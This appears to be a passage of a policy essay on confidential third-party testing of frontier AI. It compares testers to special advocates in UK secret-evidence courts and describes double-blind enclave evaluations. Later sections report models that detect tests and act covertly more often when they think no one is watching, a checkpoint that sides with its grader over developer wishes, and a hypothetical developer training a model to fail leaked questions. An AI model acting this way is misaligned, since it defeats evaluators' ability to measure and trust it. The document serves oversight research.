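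METR wants future investigators of serious incidents to have still more access, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Transcripts show what a model did and how it explained its actions. Rerunning the model under slightly different conditions can show whether that explanation was right, and training data may show where the behaviour came from.

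### When the developer has more to lose

Anthropic had little at stake in METR's earliest review. Anthropic (2025) said its pilot report was not "load-bearing" under its safety policy because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant threshold, so the policy would not have stopped the company from selling the model if METR had disagreed with the report. Opus 4.6 was already in public use when METR reviewed it. In both reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low.

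In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. Over about 11 weeks, it had given METR internal data and let it interview employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

METR found that scores on Anthropic's main index of model capabilities had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these figures included unreleased models. Outsiders who could test only the company's public models would have found the change much harder to detect.

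Anthropic redacted more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) than from any of the earlier reviews. The assessment says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

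Readers can see from that table which conclusions they have to take on trust. For example, METR reported no sign of a significant bottleneck that would stop progress, which is important for predicting whether the acceleration will last. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, which thezvi complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

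Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a reasonable argument, since other developers could copy the methods that make AI research faster. But the same details are probably among Anthropic's most valuable secrets, and outsiders can't tell how much it would have redacted for safety alone.

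METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold, which could have practical consequences. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted by thezvi, saying that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

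Anthropic let METR publish this shortly before a share sale, which showed that it would accept public disagreement about its safety thresholds even then. However, investors might have welcomed the news that Anthropic's research was speeding up, and METR still called the risk low.

METR's published reviews are strong evidence that confidential access helps reviewers find errors. None of them describes METR telling a developer that a model was too dangerous to release and then publishing that conclusion against the developer's wishes. METR may never have reached such a conclusion, but if it had, a developer's veto or METR's silent withdrawal could have kept it secret. The share of findings that become public may be close to 100 per cent for mistakes such as a miscounted survey answer, and much lower for flaws that would delay a profitable launch.

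## How courts treat secret evidence, and what an independent advocate adds

METR's reviewers have to reach a verdict and be invited back, so none of them has the sole job of arguing for the people who can't see the evidence. British courts have used lawyers in that role since the late 1990s when the government relies on secret intelligence. Judges and the lawyers have written a good deal about how well it works.

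### Why judges distrust evidence that only one side has seen

In the UK Supreme Court case *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), former detainees at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere sued the British government over its alleged part in their mistreatment. The government wanted to defend itself with material shown to the judge but not to the claimants. It argued that a judge who saw all the evidence would reach a fairer result.

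Lord Kerr, one of the judges, found this argument "deceptively attractive". The procedure would let one side largely control what the judge saw and how it was presented, and he warned that evidence "insulated from challenge may positively mislead". Suppose a surveillance report records that a man met a known terrorist every Tuesday, but doesn't mention that the terrorist was his driving instructor. A judge who reads the report without hearing that explanation may be further from the truth than one who never saw the report.

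English civil courts already had a rule for secrets, called public interest immunity. If the judge agrees that a document must stay secret, neither side can use it. Lord Kerr thought this put the government in a "healthy dilemma", because claiming secrecy too readily could deprive it of documents it needed for its own defence. If the judge could consider secret material anyway, he expected officials to be tempted to call all their material secret. AI testers could face the same temptation, because an agency that gets full credit for a classified test has little reason to work out which parts it could publish.

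The Supreme Court refused to allow the closed procedure in an ordinary claim for damages without Parliament's approval, which Parliament gave in 2013. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the retired judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out ministers' reasons for wanting it. They said that, because they could not reveal their defence, they had been paying to settle claims that might be false, and the public never learned whether the allegations were true. Excluding secret material could also hurt claimants if it supported their case. No one claimed that the new procedure was ideal, and one phrase used in the debates was "world of second-best solutions". Supporters of classified AI testing make a similar argument about nuclear weapons, where no test could be public.

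### The secret panel in Chahal's case

The British system grew out of the case of Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist. The government had held him in prison since August 1990 while it tried to deport him to India as a threat to national security. He denied that he was a threat, and the ordinary courts couldn't settle the matter because the government did not show them all its material.

In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Britain had breached Chahal's right to have a court rule on his detention, because the advisory panel that reviewed his case was not a court. The panel saw all the evidence, and its members included a Court of Appeal judge and a former president of the Immigration Appeal Tribunal. But Chahal received only an outline of the case against him and had no right to a lawyer before the panel, which could only give the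 minister advice that was kept secret.

The Court did give the panel some weight. By 13 votes to six, it rejected Chahal's separate complaint that his detention was unlawful, partly because the panel's experienced members had read all the evidence. It considered this an adequate guarantee that the minister had some grounds and was not acting arbitrarily. The Court's only source for the panel's agreement with the minister was the government's statement at the hearing.

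Testers who advise officials and publish nothing are in a similar position to Chahal's panel. They can prevent a baseless decision, but the people affected cannot answer them.

The Court cited Canada as proof that a state could do better. There, a judge heard the secret evidence without the person or their lawyer present, but a security-cleared lawyer cross-examined the witnesses in their place. The person also received a summary of the evidence with the sensitive parts removed.

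### What a special advocate may do

In 1997 Parliament created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court that can hear secret evidence with the help of special advocates. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) describes how it worked for foreign terrorism suspects whom the government detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001:

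1. The government gives the suspect and his own lawyers the "open" material. Only the judges and the special advocate receive the "closed" material.
2. Until the special advocate sees the closed material, he or she can talk freely to the suspect. After that, they can communicate only with the court's permission.
3. In the closed hearing, the special advocate can question the government's witnesses about why the material has to be secret, and argue that the suspect should see more of it.
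4. The special advocate then tests whatever remains secret and argues the suspect's case.
5. The court issues an open judgment and a closed one.

The bar on contact exists because a question can reveal a secret. If the advocate asks a man where he was on 3 March, the man learns that someone was watching that day. In one Canadian procedure, however, the cleared lawyer could stay in touch with the person even after reading all the secret evidence, according to a human rights group that took part in *A. and Others*.

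An advocate without instructions can still be useful. In a 2008 case Ouseley, then a judge, explained that special advocates can usually address whether a source is reliable, whether the evidence contradicts itself, and whether it has an innocent interpretation. But they can't supply facts that only the suspect knows. In the invented example, an advocate might suggest that the Tuesday meetings could be innocent, but could not produce the receipts for the driving lessons.

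Sometimes a special advocate is enough. In 2004 SIAC ruled that the government had no reasonable grounds for detaining a Libyan man known as M. The Court of Appeal let the ruling stand and said the case showed that detainees could get justice with the help of special advocates.

### How much the excluded person has to know

In *A. and Others*, the European Court of Human Rights considered whether nine people detained in Britain had been able to challenge the evidence against them. It accepted that the threat from al-Qaeda was real and found no sign of excessive secrecy. But it held that a special advocate can't do anything useful unless the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, which requires a gist, a summary detailed enough for him to answer.

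The gist doesn't have to reveal how the government knows something. If a man is told he is accused of attending a training camp at a certain place between certain dates, he can offer an alibi without learning who reported him. But the hearing is unfair if the open material contains only general assertions and the decision rests "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed material. The Court applied this test to each man. The last column below adds an analogous statement about an AI evaluation, which is not part of the judgment.

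| What the government told the detainee | Could he answer it? | Comparable statement about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dates and places of meetings with named suspects, purchases of particular equipment, possession of particular documents | Yes (five men) | It scored 57 per cent on a secret test of virus-growing skills, and the threshold was 60 |
| Large sums had passed through his bank account, or he had raised money by fraud; the link to terrorism stayed secret | No (two men) | It gave dangerous answers, but secret evidence shows that its safeguards are sufficient |
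| He belonged to a named extremist group | No (two men) | It passed a government test |

The middle row is the most instructive case. Both men knew a lot about the evidence, but the government had withheld the step that linked a suspicious fact to terrorism. A company or agency could likewise publish many pages about a model but leave out the one inference on which the verdict depends.

Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, adopted the rule four months later. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned three men under control orders, which heavily restricted people whom the government suspected of terrorism but had not convicted. Macdonald (2009) reported in *New Judgment* that all nine judges allowed the men's appeals. A control order could not rest decisively on material unless the person had seen at least a summary of it.

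Until then, British judges could accept a hearing as fair if the secret evidence was so strong that nothing the person said could make a difference. Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment, thought good judges and special advocates could have applied this exception without much risk of injustice. He gave it up partly because a judge often can't be sure the person has no answer. He also thought the public needed to see justice done "rather than being asked to take it on trust". Lord Hoffmann agreed with the result only because the European ruling left him no choice, and he feared that ruling would destroy the control order system.

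Courts require less disclosure when less is at stake. In the UK Supreme Court's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance brought a discrimination claim. The court, with Lord Kerr dissenting, let the Home Office rely on secret evidence without giving him a gist of it, and considered special advocates a sufficient safeguard.

### The special advocates' complaints

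Special advocates are among the system's sharpest critics. During a parliamentary inquiry after a 2004 ruling against the detention law, nine of the 13 then serving wrote that the ban on discussing closed material greatly limited their role in closed hearings. They have also complained that, in practice, they can't call their own expert witnesses. One senior special advocate resigned in 2004 because he thought his work gave false legitimacy to indefinite detention.

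When the government proposed extending closed procedures to ordinary civil claims, special advocates replied that it had not justified the change (UK Human Rights Blog, 2012). They pointed out that the bill would require a judge to grant a closed procedure whenever disclosure would damage national security, even if the case could be tried fairly without one.

Special advocates have had trouble making such criticisms in public. Parliament required a review of the 2013 law as soon as practicable after its first five years, which ended in June 2018, but ministers did not announce one until February 2021. According to a special advocate writing in the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), thirty-three special advocates, who between them had worked on every case under the law, prepared a joint submission. On 8 June they asked for clearance to publish it, and clearance came on 24 June,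 six days before the deadline for evidence. The advocate added that they had also met objections to joining the public debate, although special advocates had long given evidence to parliamentary committees. The government's submission was still unpublished that December, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice Review* (2021).

Ministers read Ouseley's report as support for the system. In its response, the UK Government maintained that closed procedures properly balance open justice with national security.

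The advocates complain that they lack information, experts and freedom to speak. None of these complaints means that a hearing without an advocate would be better.

### Errors in the US surveillance court

Congress created the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to decide whether the government may secretly monitor people it suspects of working for foreign powers. When the government applies to monitor someone, the judge usually hears only from the government, and the target doesn't know about the application. Government lawyers therefore have a special duty to tell the judge about facts that weaken their case.

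In 2015 Congress required the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to use outside advisers in some cases. The court must keep a list of at least five and appoint one when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. An adviser can argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain a technology, but does not represent the target of the surveillance.

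In December 2019, the Justice Department's Inspector General reported on four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He found 17 significant errors or omissions, seven in the first application and ten more in the renewals. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency, which was relevant to interpreting his dealings with Russians. An FBI lawyer had also altered an email to say that Page was "not a source". Four different judges had approved the applications without an outside adviser.

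The Inspector General then looked at 29 other applications to see whether Page's case was unusual. The FBI couldn't find the supporting files for four of them. In March 2020 he reported that each of the remaining 25 contained apparent errors or statements that the file did not support, about 20 per application on average. The Justice Department and the FBI later confirmed 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four of the errors material. So most of the mistakes probably made no difference to the outcome, and Page's case was much worse than the average.

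These errors could be found only by comparing the application with the file behind it, so no judge could have caught them by reading more carefully. The outside advisers would not have found many either, because Congress had designed their role around difficult questions of law, and these errors were in ordinary statements of fact.

Congress has since changed the advisers' role, but the changes would not catch such errors. In May 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to bring advisers into more cases, including sensitive ones involving politics, religion or the press, but the bill never became law. A 2024 act generally requires the court to appoint an adviser when it reviews the yearly rules for a large programme that monitors foreigners abroad. It also confines the adviser to issues the court has identified.

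### Scientists who review secret warheads

Judges and lawyers deal mostly with disputed facts about people. The work of JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the US government since 1960, is a closer technical counterpart to AI testing. Many members have security clearances, so they can examine secret work on nuclear weapons and then go back to their universities.

In 2006 JASON reviewed research by the weapons laboratories on how the plutonium cores of warheads age. The full report was classified, but the government released a summary. JASON concluded that most types of core would last at least 100 years, and that the laboratories had identified ways to deal with the others. This weakened one argument for the new warhead wanted by the NNSA, which oversees the laboratories.

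Three years later, JASON reviewed the programmes that refurbish old warheads. Its public summary said that similar methods could keep existing warheads working for decades with no expected loss of confidence. The NNSA accepted the recommendations, but complained that some findings gave a different impression when read without the classified report. Readers could not tell who was right, but they could see that independent scientists and the responsible agency disagreed, and what they disagreed about.

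In 2019 JASON also warned publicly that research on plutonium ageing had not received enough priority over the previous decade, and it called for a renewed programme of experiments.

JASON's conclusions carry weight because its members understand the physics and don't depend on the weapons laboratories for their careers. But the group does depend on government customers for work. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its long-standing contract with JASON, and the NNSA, whose work JASON reviews, stepped in to keep the group going. JASON also gives its own best judgement instead of arguing one side, so if its members share an assumption with the laboratories, nobody is assigned to challenge it.

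### What changes when the evidence concerns a model

The human rights rulings don't apply directly to AI evaluations. They protect individuals from detention and similar restrictions, while a finding about a model may cost a company money or expose the public to a risk. Courts don't have to find that a customer is entitled to a gist. Under *Tariq*'s reasoning, a cleared advocate might be enough without a gist.

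Lord Kerr's reason for distrusting one-sided evidence also applies to AI evaluations, because it concerns accuracy as well as rights. A tester who chooses the tasks, grades the answers and writes the summary can unintentionally mislead an official, just as a police force can a judge.

The developer often sees the results of a test and can argue with them, so in many cases the absent party is the public. An advocate for a suspect lacks the suspect's private knowledge, such as where he was on a given day. Members of the public seldom have private knowledge of an unreleased model, so their advocate instead lacks the knowledge of outside specialists. A virologist may know that amateurs fail at a step the test ignores, and a network engineer may know that a target is unrealistically easy. The gist should therefore be detailed enough for specialists to answer, even if most readers would not understand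 it.

Officials don't have to show the developer the NSA's results, so the developer can also be excluded. If officials withheld the results, the developer would be in much the same position as the detainees. It might know facts that could rebut the evidence, such as that the government had tested an outdated version of the model.

The two sides in a technical dispute can often run another test, which is a large advantage over a dispute about a suspect's past. An advocate who suspects that a test stopped too early can ask for it to run for another day, but a special advocate can't replay a meeting to check whether an informer lied about it.

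### A sketch of an advocate for AI evaluations

The design that follows is an inference from the courts and JASON, not a description of an existing scheme. JUSTICE's *Secret Evidence*, a 2009 report by a British human rights group, proposed "public interest advocates" to replace special advocates in disputes over public interest immunity. The report is not about AI, but the term would suit someone who represents everyone who cannot see the evidence, rather than a single client.

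Neither the tester nor the developer should appoint the advocate. In the United States, an advocate whom the Pentagon could dismiss would have little independence from the NSA. Britain's solicitor-general, a member of the government, appoints the special advocates who challenge the government's evidence. Congress could instead create a small office with its own budget and a head who serves a fixed term, or a panel of judges could appoint the advocate. Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, has done something similar by directing its own counsel to argue from the complainants' point of view in closed session.

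The advocate would need scientists more than lawyers. JASON shows that academics can hold clearances and keep their independence reasonably well. The office could have a few permanent staff and call on cleared specialists in biology, computer security or machine learning as needed. The office should see the questions, the answer key, the threshold and when it was set, the failed runs, and any drafts of the verdict. If it saw only the final report, it would be in the same position as the surveillance court's judges.

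In the invented test of help with bioweapons, a model scored 57 per cent on 200 secret questions, below the threshold of 60 per cent. If the institute concludes that the model needs no extra safeguards, the advocate has to argue that it does. The advocate's virologists might read the answer key and find eight questions on which the key was wrong and the model right. Correcting them would raise the score to 61 per cent. The institute might reply that the answers of the virologists who set the baseline should also be re-marked with the corrected key, which could justify a higher threshold. The advocate would then ask for 200 new questions, since both scores are within the margin of error of the threshold.

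The most important detail is probably whether the advocate could insist on the new questions. If it couldn't, it could suggest that the result was unreliable but not check, and if its power to insist were unlimited, it could delay a release indefinitely. A fixed allowance, such as two further tests for each evaluation, would avoid both problems, and the tester would have to give written reasons for refusing anything beyond it. Under the order, US officials have at most 30 days with a covered model, so the advocate would have to start at the same time as the testers.

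If the institute had instead concluded that restrictions were needed, the advocate would argue that the model was safe enough without them. A developer that had seen the evidence could make this argument itself. If the evidence was too secret to show the developer, the advocate should talk to the developer before reading the closed material and be able to send it written questions afterwards, with someone checking that the questions don't reveal secret information.

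The published gist would follow the test in *A. and Others*. For the virology example, it might read:

> The institute tested a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, using 200 unpublished questions about practical laboratory work. The model scored slightly below a threshold set before testing. The advocate challenged eight answers and asked for a second set of questions, and the model scored above the threshold on that set. The institute now recommends extra safeguards, and the advocate agrees.

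None of this would help anyone grow a virus. A virologist could still object that written questions about laboratory work are a poor guide to what an amateur can do at a bench, and a customer could ask whether the developer had added the safeguards. If the threshold itself had to stay secret, the gist could include whether the result was close to it.

The advocate would also need the right to publish a dissent. Without it, an advocate who disagreed with a verdict would make the process look more rigorous than it was, which is the reason one special advocate gave for resigning. The special advocates' experience in 2021 suggests setting a deadline for security clearance, perhaps two weeks, and letting someone other than the tester settle disputes over redactions.

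In court, a judge decides between the government and the advocate, but AI testing has no equivalent. The agency that ran the test could read the advocate's objections and ignore them, as the minister could ignore Chahal's panel. A legislature could give a separate panel the power to decide. Without such a panel, publishing the advocate's dissent would at least force officials to explain themselves.

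The surveillance court's history is a reason not to rely on the advocate alone. Its advisers appeared only in selected cases, and the worst errors were in factual statements that nobody had checked. An inspector should therefore pick some past evaluations at random, including routine ones, and compare every claim in their reports with the underlying records. The Inspector General found a general problem in the FBI's files by reviewing only 29 applications.

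All this would take money and time, and each extra person with access adds some risk of a leak. It would be excessive for a routine test whose results the tester publishes anyway. The case for an advocate is strongest when a verdict rests decisively on evidence the public will never see, as with the NNSA's judgement of whether a model reveals how to build a nuclear weapon.

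## How far technical safeguards can replace trust in a secret test

An advocate would have to see the secret test, so the tester and the developer would both need to trust one more person. Engineers are instead trying to reduce the need for trust through double-blind evaluations, in which the evaluator can't see the model's weights and the developer can't see the test questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced what they called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary, frontier-class model.

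### Why evaluators hide questions from developers

An evaluator who tests a closed model through its ordinary interface sends every question to the developer's servers. The developer can promise not to record the questions, but they may still enter training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Ruijie Xu's team that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid this risk by running the model on its own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights to protect a benchmark.

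A leak can raise or lower a score. The invented test of help with bioweapons has 200 questions and a threshold of 60 per cent. Suppose a model would score 65 per cent if its developer had never seen the questions. An accidental leak would probably raise that score, because the model would have learned some answers. But if a dishonest developer obtained 20 questions and trained the model to fail them, its expected score would fall to 58.5 per cent, and the model would avoid the extra safeguards.

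### How a chip can keep both secrets

The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer. The hardware encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the owner of the computer can't read it. The encryption key exists only while the enclave is running.

The chip also computes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads. It signs these fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed record, called an attestation, is evidence that a particular program is running in the enclave. If the software is open source and always builds into an identical file, outsiders can build it themselves and check that the fingerprints match.

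Trask and colleagues explain the idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short program that compares two numbers and use the attestation to check that the enclave is running it. Each then sends in a balance, and the enclave outputs only which of them is richer.

An AI evaluation is harder because each side may also want to hide some of its code. The developer's code for running a model, for example, can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code as long as those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do ordinary calculations and can't send data out of the enclave. The evaluator could then approve code it can't fully read.

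### The August 2026 pilot

Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for two separate evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran one of them. It used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other evaluation with its own prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. The non-profit OpenMined wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated both evaluations.

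The procedure has six main steps:

1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and code. Either side can share a dummy version of its material so that the other can write code that works with it.
2. **Launch.** One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can also switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
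3. **Attestation.** Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and checks them against the software it expects.
4. **Upload.** The weights and prompts travel into the enclave over encrypted connections.
5. **Approval.** Each side reviews the other's code, including any blacked-out parts. Nothing runs until both approve.
6. **Release.** The model answers the prompts, and the enclave releases the output to one side or both, as they agreed beforehand.

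Trask and colleagues' general design lets only summary scores out of the enclave. In AVERI's evaluation, the enclave also released the model's answers in encrypted form, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. This gave AVERI better evidence than scores alone, since its staff could read the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see either evaluator's prompts or the responses.

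The pilot was a large advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and UK AISI, which used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of public biology data. Trask and colleagues now see legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, ahead of the extra computation required. They put that extra computation at less than 5 per cent, citing measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

### What the attestation proves

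If the enclave works as designed, the attestation shows that the software both sides approved ran on the weights and prompts they supplied, and that neither side saw the other's secret. UK AISI and other testers now have to get a contractual guarantee that the developer won't log their queries, and the enclave would give them a technical one.

The pilot fell short of the design in three ways. Running the model using only open-source components would have taken a major engineering project, so Google kept some proprietary code that was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get matching fingerprints, because the build process uses private keys. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

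Google's role in verification matters because the enclave ran on Google's cloud. Enclaves are meant to protect users from a dishonest cloud company, which would have to conspire with the chipmaker to read their data. In the pilot, Google was also the model's developer and had a possible interest in seeing the questions. The pilot therefore gave good protection against accidental leaks but weaker protection against Google deliberately trying to read the questions. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would reduce that risk.

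Even a well-designed enclave depends on its hardware and software. *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier proposal for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, also requires trust in the hardware vendor. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems when it audited a system that uses enclaves to process WhatsApp messages. Eight were severe enough that an attacker might have bypassed the privacy guarantees, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026).

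### What it leaves unproven

An attestation does not show whether the questions were good. In the invented virology test, the answer key was wrong on eight questions. An enclave would have run that test as written and produced the same misleading score of 57 per cent.

The attestation also does not show that customers use the model the evaluator tested. Google could have submitted a more cautious version of Gemini, and the approved code would have run on it just as well. To rule this out, someone would need to compare a fingerprint of the tested weights with one of the weights on Google's public servers, and those servers would need an attestation too. Trask and colleagues describe no such comparison. An easier check would be to send the public product some of the same prompts and compare the answers, but this would reveal those prompts to Google.

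The technology also can't make anyone publish a bad result. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of models from several, including Google DeepMind. The pilot was meant to test the method, and customers would have learned little from a score about Google's latest products. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before the announcement. Google therefore risked little, and the pilot is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if the result could delay an important release.

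### Private questions still need outside checks

Government testers increasingly want questions that models have never seen. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. It has 600 questions about work that could be useful or harmful, such as how to make a particular protein. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale said that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on those tests without being equally good at the subject. Scale therefore keeps the data private.

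About 30 models averaged roughly 50 per cent accuracy on DualChem, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Experts wrote the questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. But an outside chemist who can't see the questions can't tell whether the best models missed a third of them because they lacked the knowledge or because some of the answers were disputed. If Scale tested closed models through their ordinary interfaces, the developers have already received all 600 questions. An enclave would have prevented that, but the chemist still couldn't have checked the questions.

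A tester can partly make up for secrecy by showing the full set to a second group of experts, publishing sample questions, or regularly retiring questions and publishing the old ones. Specialists can use the retired questions to find mistakes in past tests and judge whether the current one deserves trust. AILuminate's reserve makes it easier to rotate questions. Publishing retired questions works for harmless chemistry, but not for a nuclear answer key, which would be just as dangerous after retirement.

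Cryptography could also stop a tester from changing a secret test unnoticed, although the pilot didn't use it for this. Before testing a model, the institute in the virology example could publish a fingerprint of a file containing its questions, answer key and threshold. If it later published the file, or showed it to an inspector, anyone with the file could recompute the fingerprint and see whether the institute had raised the threshold after learning the score. The file should include random text, because otherwise someone who knew the rest of its contents could work out the threshold by trying every number from 1 to 100. This check wouldn't show whether the original threshold was sensible.

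### Three levels of access

AVERI's evaluation used advanced cryptography to protect a simple kind of test, in which an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads the answers. Researchers call this black-box access. Deeper access lets an evaluator examine the calculations that produce those answers.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sorts access into three levels based only on what an evaluator gets. These levels don't describe how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions, as the AI Assurance Levels do.

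| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internal data, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in abilities |
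| AL3 | White-box: full access to internal calculations, and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A model with radically new abilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The information an evaluator needs can include details of the training data, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. The evaluator also needs time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some assessments last more than 20 working days. A week of white-box access might be less useful than a month of black-box access if the evaluator has to write new tools first.

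Black-box access can be more useful than it sounds, because it can include a helpful-only model. If that model writes a working attack, the evaluator can confirm the capability without inspecting the model's internals. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may need better prompts or may be deliberately underperforming.

### Models that know they are being tested

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box results are becoming weaker evidence because models increasingly recognise tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested may behave worse with customers. METR had the same worry about Claude Opus 4.6.

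In an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, researchers from Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning that o3 writes before it acts. When they removed passages speculating that it was in a test, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the model's stated belief and then measured its behaviour. But they studied only one model in artificial situations, so the size of the effect may not apply to others.

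Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it is aware of being tested. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model, meaning the numbers the model computes as it processes text, it found signs of unspoken test awareness 6.5 per cent of the time. The model mentioned being tested only 0.8 per cent of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to test awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of bad behaviour increased. An outside evaluator with only black-box access couldn't have run either experiment.

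Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume test awareness always affects black-box results. This is probably too strong for tests of ability, where a success is convincing even if the model knew it was being tested. It is more persuasive for tests of deception, since a deceptive model has a reason to behave well when watched. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because its business is evaluating models, but developers already give their own staff most of the access it wants. Apollo asks for unedited reasoning, internal activity, models with fewer safeguards, the ability to retrain them, and any tools the developer has for making a model less suspicious of tests.

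A double-blind evaluation prevents the model from seeing the questions in advance, but the model may still detect that it is being tested when it receives 500 consecutive requests for dangerous advice. In WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says more broadly that it is very hard to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the tested setting.

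Even full access to a finished model might not be enough. Apollo also argues, in work that MINT Research summarises, that bad behaviour could appear partway through training and then become hidden. Apollo tested versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version sided with the grader over the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for an earlier version. Apollo wants outside assessors to examine such intermediate versions, the training data and the developer's response to warning signs, none of which an attestation for the final test can supply.

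### Looking inside a model without copying it

Developers have a good reason to limit white-box access, because an evaluator with the weights could copy the whole product. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. For example, the evaluator could look for hidden triggers that change how the model behaves, or adjust the model's internal activity and see what happens.

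*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes a way for outside evaluators to measure a model's internal activity without seeing its weights. The model would run in protected hardware, evaluators would take measurements through a standard interface, and a checkpoint would limit what data could leave. This would help them look for problems that black-box tests can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove.

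According to the paper, the protected hardware is ready for use, but the interface is still a design that has to be built and tested. The interface is also harder to get right, because the detailed measurements evaluators need also reveal trade secrets. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can help an outsider work out its size and structure. The interface has to release enough for an evaluator to detect a hidden objective, but not so much that a competitor could learn how the model works.

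The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to map such risks. With support from Google, and after consulting 39 experts, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, compare six types of access, from sending queries to using the developer's computing infrastructure. They rate the severity of seven risks for each type:

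- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities
- tampering with it
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure of information
- stolen login details
- access that continues after the work has ended

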